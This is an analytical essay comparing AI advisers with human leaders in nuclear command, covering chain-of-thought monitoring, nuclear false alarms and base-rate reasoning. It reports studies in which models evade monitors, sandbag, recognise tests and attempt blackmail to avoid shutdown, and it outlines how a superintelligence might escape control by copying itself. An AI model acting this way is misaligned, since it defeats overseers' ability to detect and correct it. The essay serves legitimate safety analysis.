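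Even a detector this good could be hard to use in a crisis. Suppose one decision in 1,000 involves the hidden reasoning it is meant to detect. In 100,000 decisions, it would catch 99 of the 100 that do, but it would also flag about 3,800 of the other 99,900, so only one flag in 39 would be correct. A duty officer facing incoming missiles wouldn't have time to get every flag reviewed, as a software company can over the following week. After a month of mostly false flags, the officer would probably stop checking them.

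People who build AI systems for dangerous settings may trust the systems' written reasoning too readily. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated this written reasoning as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, the figure was 17 of 27, though that is a small sample.

### A more capable model that reveals less

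In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that readable reasoning was a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety and worth protecting. Monitorability is the degree to which somebody reading the reasoning can detect misbehaviour. That December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* welcomed this weakness, which makes it hard for a model to keep anything out of its reasoning.

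OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with its flagship model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, that Astra could control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and could sometimes complete certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI called the fall in monitorability "substantial" in the model's technical documentation, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

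OpenAI reports that Astra also behaved better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But a monitor would also raise half as many flags if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor caught only half as much of it. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since OpenAI reports improvements on other alignment tests, and the evasion appeared largely when testers had asked for it. Still, when a newer model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, a lower count of detected faults is weaker evidence that it is safer.

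OpenAI found no sign that Astra was concealing messages inside ordinary-looking text, and it infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits METR's argument, but that argument depends on which tasks need little reasoning, and there are more of them as models improve, just as a grandmaster sees at a glance what a club player has to work out on paper. If a superintelligence could plan a deception without writing anything down, its written reasoning might contain no trace of the plan.

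How easily an AI system can be inspected also depends on its design. Astra uses "looped" transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more of its reasoning before it produces any text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the example it set. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read the models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company behind Astra to lead work on an industry standard. Governments could require readable reasoning in any AI system involved with nuclear weapons, even if the system performed less well as a result, but they can't redesign how a president thinks.

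### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators can inspect a model by reading its reasoning or by running it through many simulated crises and counting its errors. The second method works only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to cite and apply written rules against deception before acting. The training was meant to reduce "covert actions", such as lying, secretly breaking rules or sabotaging work. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that, in 26 settings unlike those used in the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the rate at which the models' reasoning mentioned that the situation was a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3 and from 0.9%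 to 5.5% in o4-mini.

Safety training was not the only cause of this evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In another OpenAI training run, which aimed only to improve capabilities, the rate rose from 2.0% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one. These figures include only recognition that the models expressed in writing. The real rate could be higher, or the later version may just have commented more on its surroundings.

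Apollo Research found in further experiments on o3 that reasoning about being tested made covert actions less likely. Some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, and the published figures don't show how much. But models often guessed the purpose of a test wrongly, and sometimes guessed it correctly and misbehaved anyway. Apollo didn't think the models of 2025 were capable of the most worrying kinds of deception. OpenAI added in its own account that the results depended on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning, an ability that later declined with Astra.

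A model that can recognise tests can misbehave far more often in real use than in testing. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 5% of all other cases. It will misbehave in 0.1 × 5%, or 0.5%, of tests. In real use, if it never mistakes a real case for a test, the rate will be 5%, ten times higher. Running a million more tests would measure the 0.5% more precisely but would not correct the error, because it is a statistical bias. Defenders of AI command point out that engineers can run software through ten thousand versions of a crisis, which helps with this problem only if those versions are realistic enough for the model to treat them as real.

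A model's internal activity can also contain information about whether it is being tested, even when the model doesn't write it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier that reads this activity and tries to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. The probe did better than chance in all six open-weight models examined. Given one prompt of each kind, it ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time at the best layer, compared with 50% for guessing. This moderate signal shows that the information is present, but not whether it affects behaviour. Testing that requires changing the information inside the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

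### Reading and editing the model's internal state

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with Claude models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates an internal state made up of thousands of numbers. The researchers wanted to know which words a given state was disposing the model to write, now or later. They calculated how a tiny change to the state at one layer would alter the final layer, from which the model's next word comes. Then they averaged this effect over a thousand passages of text. In symbols, the result for layer *ℓ* is a matrix

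*J_ℓ* = E[ ∂*h*_final,*t′* / ∂*h*_*ℓ*,*t* ],

where *h*_*ℓ*,*t* is the internal state at layer *ℓ* and position *t* in the text, *t′* is the same position or a later one, and E is the average. Multiplying the current state by this matrix and converting the result into scores for each word in the vocabulary gives a ranked list. Averaging matters because it separates concepts that the model could put into words in many contexts from those that happened to affect one sentence.

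Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test of whether the words read from a model's internal state affect its processing or merely accompany it. When the model has to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears on the list of these words, though it is in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. An aide can ask a human leader what he is thinking but can't replace that thought with another and see what he does.

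The most relevant experiment put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the role of an email assistant. The messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the assistant down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. But internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared before it had written anything, and in 71% of runs its reasoning stated that the scenario was a test. When the researchers removed these patterns and repeated the experiment, the model stated that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7%.

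A tester who saw no failures in 180 independent runs could normally say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate was below about 1.7% (roughly 3 divided by the number of runs). These runs weren't fully independent, because they came from only six prompts. A larger problem is that the model had recognised most of them as tests. But the 7% figure isn't an estimate of how often the model would blackmail a real executive, because removing the patterns puts the network in a state that it wouldn't enter in normal use. Gurnee and colleagues also stress that the model still refused in most of the edited runs, often on the ground that blackmail is wrong, so recognising the test was only one cause of its good behaviour.

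People who play a war game know that it is a game, and an examiner cannot remove that knowledge to see what they would do in a real conflict. Gurnee and colleagues came closer to doing this with a model, and they found a fault that ordinary testing had missed.

The method finds only concepts that match a single unit of the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one. Anthropic estimates that the patterns it reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When researchers replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while a model was handling a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language, but it went on continuing the passage in fluent Spanish. The model is so practised at continuing text that it doesn't use the readable part of the network to do it. Gurnee and colleagues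 accept that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might not use that part either. The shoppers' denials suggest that much of human thought is hidden in a similar way.

Models may also make the opposite mistake and take a real crisis for a test. No nuclear attack has happened since these systems have existed, so whenever a model has been asked to respond to one as if it were under way, the attack was not real. A warning of a real attack might well look like another test, and a model that took it for one could treat its recommendation as having no consequences. Officers can make this mistake too, but they can call a colleague and ask whether an exercise is on.

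### What limits a leader's power

Leaders rely on other people to carry out their orders, and in past crises some officers held back. Leaders also sleep, fall ill and die, and they can follow only one conversation at a time. These limits restrain them considerably over months and years, and death has ended the rule of many people whom no court or parliament could remove.

Checks on a leader are weakest when a mistake would do the most harm, in the eight minutes after a warning of nuclear attack. The American launch procedure deliberately bypasses most of them, since officers verify only that the order is authentic. The vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare a president unable to serve, but they would have to agree before the missiles arrived.

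Software doesn't sleep, can run in thousands of copies, and can process a report in seconds. But today's systems depend on people to supply their electricity, repair their chips and decide what they are connected to. A superintelligence would presumably start out with the same dependence. Some argue that it could end that dependence. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. If it could copy itself to machines that its owners didn't control, shutting down the original would achieve little. It might also persuade or pay people to help, or exploit flaws in the computers that confined it.

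AI systems already have some of these skills. OpenAI judges that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Having the skill doesn't give a system a reason to use it against its owners, though agents did act without authorization in several incidents in 2026. The argument about superintelligence holds only if the same system has a wrong goal, the ability to escape and an opportunity. Critics can reasonably reply that engineers have a chance to prevent each of these.

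The simplest argument that AI systems are easier to restrain than human leaders is that people can switch software off or pause it, whereas a country cannot pause its president for a few weeks while it improves security. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. It tightened its security requirements and kept a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs paused until it could move them to environments that met the new standard.

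But OpenAI was pausing internal work on a model that the public wasn't yet using. Suppose instead that a country's early-warning network had relied on such a model for ten years to sort satellite data. Switching it off during a crisis would leave officers with raw data they were out of practice at reading, so they might keep it running even if they suspected it was faulty. The same problem would arise with ordinary software, well short of superintelligence, once enough depended on it. Open-weight models are hard to restrain for a different reason. Nobody can recall the 12 that Young tested, because people all over the world may have copies.

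Limiting an AI system's access is more promising for weapons than for advice, since engineers can keep the system disconnected from the firing circuit. A system that advises a president needs intelligence reports and a way to display its output, which lets it influence the one person with authority to launch. With today's models, the main danger may be an unintentional error that a hurried reader accepts. A superintelligence might also be able to steer a particular president to the decision it was aiming for by choosing which true facts to show and in what order.

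Anti-deception training cut the rate of covert actions in o3 and o4-mini by a factor of about thirty, a larger correction than any adviser has achieved with a dishonest leader. But o4-mini's rate rose from 0.3% to 0.8% after Apollo Research and OpenAI gave it further training in skills such as coding. In another experiment, they first trained a model to have a hidden goal, sabotaging its successor, and then applied the anti-deception training. This largely suppressed the goal, but more intensive testing still found cases in which the model pursued it. They did not make the model resist the anti-deception training. A superintelligence with the wrong goal might resist by behaving well until the training stopped, and its makers would have difficulty distinguishing this from successful training.

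Frequent replacement also limits how long a bad model stays in service. Companies release new models every few months, whereas an autocrat can rule for decades. But each replacement makes some earlier test results out of date. What overseers had learned about reading Sol's reasoning was a poor guide to reading Astra's. Aides to a human leader can draw on years of experience with the same person, unless a stroke changes how the leader thinks or an election brings in someone new.

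Better control over AI systems could also weaken the restraints on leaders. Each officer who relays or checks an order might doubt it and refuse to carry it out. If a government replaced those officers with software that its leader could inspect, correct and switch off at will, nobody would be left in the chain of command to refuse the leader's order.

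## How leaders and officers acted in nuclear crises and false alarms

Officers have several times been in a position to stop a nuclear alarm from reaching a leader, or to stop a colleague from firing, and some did. How they caught the error matters for the comparison with AI, because software can run a routine cross-check at least as dependably as an officer. It is much less clear whether software would discount readings from its own instruments or talk a panicking commander out of an order.

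### Alarms that people disbelieved

On 5 October 1960, a new radar at Thule in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for such attacks. The warning carried a probability of 99.9%, according to the political scientist Nathan Orlando, quoted by the Russian-language news outlet RTVI. The radar had picked up the Moon rising over Norway. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, far longer than one from a missile. The usual explanation is that the equipment matched the Moon's echo to a later pulse, which made the Moon look about as close as an incoming missile.

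Staff at the station explained the mistake before NORAD told the president. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York that day for a United Nations meeting, and in later accounts a senior NORAD officer gave this as a reason to doubt the report. How much the visit mattered is unclear. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, says briefly that people quickly recognised the report as false.

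The best-known officer to doubt a warning is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who was covering a supervisor's shift at a satellite control centre on the night of 25 September 1983. *Too Close for Comfort*, a study by Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) for the London institute Chatham House, reconstructs what happened. Shortly after midnight, the system reported five incoming American missiles. Protocol required Petrov to tell his superiors at once, because they would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. But Soviet doctrine expected a much larger first strike, so five missiles seemed far too few to him, and the system could not find their trails. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that he knew the system was new and had gone through little testing. He reported a false alarm, then waited another 15 to 20 minutes to learn whether he was right.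 The satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. His superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol.

Accounts differ on what Petrov did and how much depended on it. Orlando writes that Petrov did nothing, and that his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had passed the warning on. Lewis and colleagues think that somebody higher up might also have concluded that the alarm was false. They cite Valery Yarynich, a general who had run nuclear command and control in the Soviet General Staff, on the unreliable system's frequent false alarms. Generals who had seen many of them would have had their own reasons for doubt. Most of what we know about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave about twenty years later, when he knew he had been right.

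### The base rate behind Petrov's doubt

Suppose that a warning system raises one false alarm a year, that a real attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, and that the system detects 99% of real attacks. In a thousand years it will raise about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.99 real ones. The probability that a given alarm is real is

0.00099 / (0.00099 + 1) ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%. The detector may be excellent, but nearly all its alarms will still be false because attacks are so much rarer than faults. Statisticians call the underlying frequency of attacks the base rate, and people often forget it when a screen starts flashing.

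The 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption, and the record since 1945 gives only indirect evidence about it. The data on false alarms are better. The 2012 collection and the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) together document five in American systems between 3 October 1979 and 6 June 1980. At that rate of seven or eight a year, and under the 1 in 1,000 assumption, only about 0.013% of alarms would be real.

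The small number of missiles Petrov counted also lowers the probability that the attack was real. If only one real attack in 50 would begin with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms show so few, seeing five is 25 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack. This reduces the original 0.1% to about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000.

But political tensions that autumn made an attack more plausible. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and Moscow feared the American missiles due to arrive in Europe. An officer who put the chance of an attack that year at 1 in 20 should have given an alarm a 4.7% probability of being real, before considering how many missiles it reported.

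A similar calculation shows how a computer could report an attack with 99.9% certainty when its radar picked up echoes from the rising moon. Perhaps the figure meant that such echoes would appear by chance in only one hour in a thousand. If the yearly risk of an attack is 1 in 1,000, the chance that one begins in any particular hour is about 1 in 8.8 million. The echoes would raise that to roughly 1 in 8,800, which is high enough to justify calling the radar station in Greenland but far too low to justify a launch.

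Whether to wait also depends on the stakes. If an alarm has a 0.1% chance of being real, launching makes sense only if failing to strike back before the missiles land would be about a thousand times worse than starting a nuclear war by mistake. If the chance is 4.7%, it would have to be about twenty times worse. Even the lower ratio is hard to believe for a country whose submarines could retaliate after the missiles land.

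A machine given these numbers and told to weigh the consequences would also have waited, since the calculation is simple. Choosing the prior, the probability of an attack before the alarm sounds, is harder because there are no real attacks to train on. If engineers trained the machine only on alarms from the record, it would learn to dismiss every alarm, so they would probably add simulated attacks. If half the training alarms then came from attacks, and nobody corrected for it, the machine would start from a prior of 50% instead of 0.1%, about 500 times too high.

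Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* suggests that software trained on the doctrine of the time might well have launched, and that a different officer might have taken five missiles for an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. But that doctrine also held that a first strike would be massive, so the same training could have given the software Petrov's best reason to doubt the alarm. The commentary concedes that very good AI might have shown restraint, perhaps more than some people would. Petrov's distrust of the new satellite system would have been harder to reproduce, because the designers would have had to tell the software how often the satellites failed before anyone had used them long enough to know.

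### Errors that a routine check caught

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, falsely showed a Soviet missile attack. According to documents in the National Security Archive, staff were testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation passed into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly how this had happened. The press reported instead that somebody had loaded the wrong tape.

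Missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. But officers could check the radars and satellites directly, and after six minutes the satellite data still showed no missiles. NORAD staff later told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought the warning was very probably false almost from the start.

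The screens in the three places agreed because they all received the same false data, so three screens were no better evidence than one. The sensors were useful because the fault had not affected them. Suppose a radar network independent of the satellites confirms 99% of real attacks and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm in the same few minutes. If it also reported missiles, the probability that the attack was real would rise from 0.1% to about 91%, while another screen showing the same data would leave it at 0.1%.

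NORAD's computers produced more false alarms in June 1980. They regularly sent messages giving the number of missiles detected, which was normally 000. When a 46-cent chip apparently failed, 2s replaced some of the zeros, and the messages showed first 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had detected nothing. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, assured President Jimmy Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible step, but also told him that engineers could not get the suspect chip to fail again.

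Robert Gates, who later headed the CIA, told a more dramatic story about these alarms. In his account, William Odom, a military aide, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that America had to hit back, and was a minute away from ringing the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, while Lewis and colleagues place it in June 1980. Odom's notes from the time, made public in 2020, cast doubt on whether it happened this way, and Brzezinski may have merged two alarms. Odom did receive a call at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, about a single missile off the coast of Oregon. Writers like the story because it brings the president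 within a minute of a decision, but it is much weaker evidence than the record of the computer fault.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian rocket and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Moscow weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the crews. Officers alerted Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. A few minutes of ordinary tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Lewis and colleagues list the episode as a near miss. Some specialists doubt that it came close to a decision to launch, and Yeltsin, who was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, had political reasons to publicize it.

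Routine precautions can also alarm the other side. After the 1980 incidents, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American crews preparing and raise their own alert, which American officers would then see. A Pentagon official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

### Officers who stopped each other

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships tried to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface by dropping practice depth charges. The United States had told Moscow that it would use such charges, but Moscow had not told the submarine commanders. B-59 carried nuclear torpedoes, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff. He wondered aloud whether war had started and said his crew would sink the American ships even if they died doing it. Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer on board,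 persuaded him to wait for instructions, and the submarine surfaced.

Savitsky's words come from the recollections of Vadim Orlov, who was on board, published forty years later. The deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, seems to have helped calm the captain, though popular versions credit Arkhipov alone. The rules also mattered, because three senior officers had to agree to a launch on B-59, whereas on the other three submarines in the group the captain and the political officer were enough. Nobody knows whether Savitsky would have gone ahead without Arkhipov or changed his mind a minute later.

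In November 1983, Soviet leaders feared that Able Archer, a NATO exercise, was cover for an attack, and put real warheads on some of their weapons. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, recommended that the United States not do the same. Brookings presents this as a human judgment that software following standard procedure would probably not have made.

Another incident comes close to being an experiment, because two officers received the same warning and responded differently. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, had a telephone signal to warn of an imminent Soviet attack: two calls a minute apart, with three short breaths in each. The signal came in November 1962, after the Soviet authorities had arrested him. Gervase Cowell, the British intelligence chief in Moscow, guessed that Penkovsky had given up his codes and did not report the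 warning, although he should have. The CIA officer who received the same signal followed his instructions and passed it on. His superiors made further checks, which led the Soviet Union to expel an American diplomat. Cowell guessed well, but the CIA officer's report did not start a war either.

### Impaired leaders

By most accounts, James Schlesinger, Richard Nixon's defence secretary, told commanders in the summer of 1974 to check with him or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before carrying out any nuclear order from the president. Nixon was facing impeachment and reportedly drinking heavily. Newspapers carried a vaguer version of the story within weeks of Nixon's resignation that August, and the detail about nuclear orders comes largely from later accounts. No written instruction has been found, so what Schlesinger said and who heard it are uncertain. If he did say it, a senior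 official had found the president too unpredictable and had improvised a safeguard that had no basis in the launch procedure and would have required officers to disobey the president.

Nixon also cultivated a reputation for rashness as a bargaining tactic, which makes it harder to tell what was an act. The evidence on other leaders is uneven too. Lewis and colleagues' source for Yeltsin's drinking on a visit to Washington is a book in which a friend of Bill Clinton recorded their conversations. White House gate logs suggest that Max Jacobson, a doctor nicknamed "Doctor Feelgood", visited John F. Kennedy more than thirty times. Such logs are among the most solid evidence of this kind, but they record only the doctor's arrival, not how well Kennedy was thinking afterwards. In October 1962 nearly all his advisers recommended air strikes on Cuba, but he chose a naval blockade and quiet diplomacy.

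François Mitterrand left France's launch codes at home in the previous day's suit in May 1981, just after taking office. A retired colonel, writing in the men's magazine *Maxim*, told a similar story in which Jimmy Carter's suit went to the dry cleaner. Senator Sam Nunn returned from a tour of American NATO bases in 1974 and reported that some of the people guarding nuclear weapons were addicted to drugs.

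This is good evidence that unfit people have held nuclear authority, but much weaker evidence of how they would have used it, because historians have no documented case of a leader receiving a serious attack warning while drunk.

### How researchers choose the cases

Lewis and colleagues looked for cases in which misjudgment or misperception nearly led to nuclear use, to show how prudent judgment helped prevent it. They list 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002. They left out weapons accidents and the Berlin crisis of 1961, which they thought was driven by deliberate hedging on both sides. They also left out a suggestion that the United States considered giving France nuclear weapons for the battle of Dien Bien Phu. Only four of the 13 incidents began with a warning system, and Thule isn't among them.

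*12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) is a later, shorter list by two of the same researchers. Bennett, who proposes case studies for assessing nuclear risk, counts 12 cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously considered using them or might have done so. He separately counts 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation. The totals happen to be similar, but they count different things.

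Secrecy distorts every such list. Britain and the United States have released more information than most nuclear powers, so their mistakes are easier to find. The 2014 list has no Chinese or North Korean incidents, but Lewis and colleagues warn against taking the absence of such incidents as a sign of safety.

The researchers looked for prudence in cases that had ended well, which is a more awkward problem for the comparison with machines. Their list shows that good judgment has sometimes stopped an error, but it cannot show what share of officers would have judged as well as Petrov did. Measuring that would require testing many officers in the same situation.

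Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, used similar incidents to study organisations rather than individuals. According to the National Security Archive's summary, *The Limits of Safety* (1993) treats the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as "normal accidents", which complex systems can be expected to produce. Sagan thought officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless technician because this spared them from questioning the design. He also argued the same alarms could have gone much worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. The history of NORAD's computers supports his view. Before the 1979 alarm, its officers had recommended a separate machine for testing software, but the request failed for lack of funds. They got one only after the alarms of 1979 and 1980.

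### Orlando's case for human deviation

Orlando thinks the same history is a reason to keep people in command. In "Salvific User Error", an article in the strategy journal Survival (2026), he credits human judgment with averting nuclear war. By RTVI's account, he argues that officers did this by departing from their instructions when common sense required it. He draws on the deterrence theorists Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling for the idea that safety depends on time, communication and the chance to reconsider. He believes that doubt and fear, which may look like defects in a commander, help keep deterrence stable. He expects AI to lack both and to cope badly with unfamiliar situations. He would let it analyse intelligence but not decide whether to launch.

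The cases of Petrov and Cowell fit this argument well, but the NORAD alarms, which Orlando also cites, do not, because in 1960 and 1979 people found the errors by doing their jobs.

People who are free to depart from procedure can also do so in ways that make nuclear war more likely. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked for preparations for a nuclear demonstration. According to Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to one of Prime Minister Golda Meir's advisers, Dayan raised this at the end of a meeting, after the chief of staff, who would probably have objected, had left. Meir refused. The adviser was so worried that Dayan might not pass on her refusal that he urged her to tell the head of the nuclear agency herself. Azaryahu gave this account in 2008, and much of the episode remains secret.

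Having a second officer present doesn't always restrain a commander. On B-130, another of the submarines sent to Cuba, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to ready torpedoes largely because he feared that the political officer would report him for reluctance.

Official procedures can leave one person able to fire a nuclear weapon. On 27 October 1962, an American spy plane strayed over Soviet territory, and two fighters took off from Alaska to escort it home. Under the alert rules then in force, the fighters carried nuclear missiles. Each pilot was alone in his cockpit and could physically fire his missile without anyone's permission, so Sagan concluded that the only remaining control was the pilots' discipline.

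Requiring officers to agree before firing lowers the chance of a wrongful launch but raises the chance that a justified order is blocked. Suppose that each of three officers under attack has a 10% chance of wrongly wanting to launch, and that they decide independently. If all three must agree, as on B-59, the chance of a wrongful launch is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If any one of them can fire alone, it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. In a real submarine the officers share the heat, the noise and the captain's fear, so requiring agreement will reduce the risk by less than this. If each officer also has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing a justified order, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is about 27%.

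Orlando's argument is therefore strongest for posts where one person's doubt is enough to stop a launch. A machine that always followed its instructions might have caused a disaster in Arkhipov's place, but it might have been safer than a frightened pilot in one of those fighters.

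## What the absence of nuclear war since 1945 shows about human reliability

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 9 August 1945, despite the incidents at NORAD and aboard B-59. People who trust human command treat those 81 years as evidence that it is safe. An unsafe system could also have gone that long without nuclear use by chance, so the strength of this evidence depends on how likely that was.

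If the risk of nuclear war is *p* every year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of getting through 81 years without one is (1 − *p*)^81. That is 92% if the yearly risk is 0.1%, 44% if it is 1%, 19% if it is 2%, and 5% if it is 3.7%. So someone who in 1945 thought yearly risks of 0.1% and 1% equally likely should now favour the lower figure by only about two to one.

If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of at least one in the next century is 63%. If the risk is 0.1% a year, the chance is about 10%. Bunn (2026) warns in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that even a risk that small adds up over the long term.

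### How large a risk 81 years can rule out

Under the statistical rule of three, an event that has not happened in *n* independent trials has a probability below about 3/*n* per trial, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from finding the probability *p* that would leave only a 5% chance of no events in *n* trials. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. If each year is treated as an independent trial, 81 years without nuclear war put the upper limit on the annual risk at 3/81, or 3.7%, which would make nuclear war in the next century almost certain.

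In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) used the exact form of this calculation for war between the United States and Russia. They counted only the 37 years from 1975 because they assumed that both countries had used roughly the same warning systems and procedures since then. Their upper limit was 8% a year, and they admitted that many readers would find this too high to be a useful test.

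The 95% means that if the risk were above the limit, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. This is different from a 95% chance that the risk is below the limit. Calculating a probability for the risk itself requires choosing a starting belief about it.

To estimate an unknown probability, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace first assumed that every value from 0 to 100% was equally likely. After *s* events in *n* trials, his estimate of the chance of an event in the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so 81 years without nuclear war give a yearly risk of 1/83, or about 1.2%. His assumption is odd for nuclear war, because it treats a yearly risk of 99% as just as plausible as one of 1%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting assumption, puts more weight on values near 0 and 100% and gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6%, which is about half of Laplace's estimate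 from the same record.

Both methods also start counting just after the only nuclear war. If 1945 is included, there has been one war in 82 years, and Laplace's estimate roughly doubles to 2/84, or 2.4%. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, give good reasons for treating that war as different, because scientists invented the weapons during it and only the United States had them, so it had no nuclear retaliation to fear. Still, American leaders used the weapons deliberately. This is some reason to credit deterrence more than leaders' good character for the absence of nuclear war since. However, American presidents later fought in Korea and Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, even though their opponents had none.

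### Why the yearly risk has not been constant

The conditions under which nuclear war has been avoided have changed since 1945 and are still changing. The United States was the only nuclear power then, and now there are nine. American and Russian arsenals have shrunk since their Cold War peaks, as Barrett notes in *False Alarms, True Dangers*. The satellites and computers behind the alarms of 1979 to 1983 did not exist in the 1940s, and leaders as different as Stalin, Kennedy and Yeltsin have held launch authority. In 2025 India and Pakistan fought what Bunn describes as the first large-scale air combat, with missile and drone strikes, between nuclear-armed states. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) reports that some states without nuclear weapons have been reconsidering whether to acquire them since the invasion of Ukraine.

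When the risk of nuclear war varies from year to year, the chance of avoiding it over a whole period is the product of the chances of avoiding it in each year. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore evidence about the total risk over the period, but only weak evidence about the risk in any particular year.

John F. Kennedy guessed that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was one in three. Suppose he was right, and that the risk in each of the other 80 years was 0.1%. The chance of reaching 2026 without a war would have been 2/3 × 0.999^80, or 62%. A steady risk of 0.6% a year would give the same chance, so counting peaceful years cannot distinguish the two cases. But in the first case, most of the risk came in a single month, so leaders would have passed one severe test of their judgment and hardly been tested in the other 80 years.

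### Whether survivors see a biased record

Anybody who counts peaceful years has to be alive to count them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have wiped them out. Let *P* be the chance of a catastrophe in some period, and *Q* the chance that humanity survives it. Among histories with survivors, the proportion that contain a catastrophe is

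*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

In their example, *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, so the formula gives about 9%. Survivors who judged the risk by their own past would therefore underestimate the true 50% risk by a factor of 5.5. As *Q* approaches zero, this factor grows without limit, and a clean record becomes worthless as a guide to the risk.

Ćirković and his colleagues write mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, and mention nuclear war only as an example of a man-made risk. How far their argument applies to nuclear war depends on *Q*. Scouras (2019) says in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that people "carelessly" describe nuclear war as a threat to humanity's existence. If humanity had a 95% chance of surviving a nuclear war, and *P* were still 50%, the factor would be only 1.03. Baum and colleagues give the effect more weight, because a large war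 would have left most people alive today dead or unborn, including potential readers of their paper.

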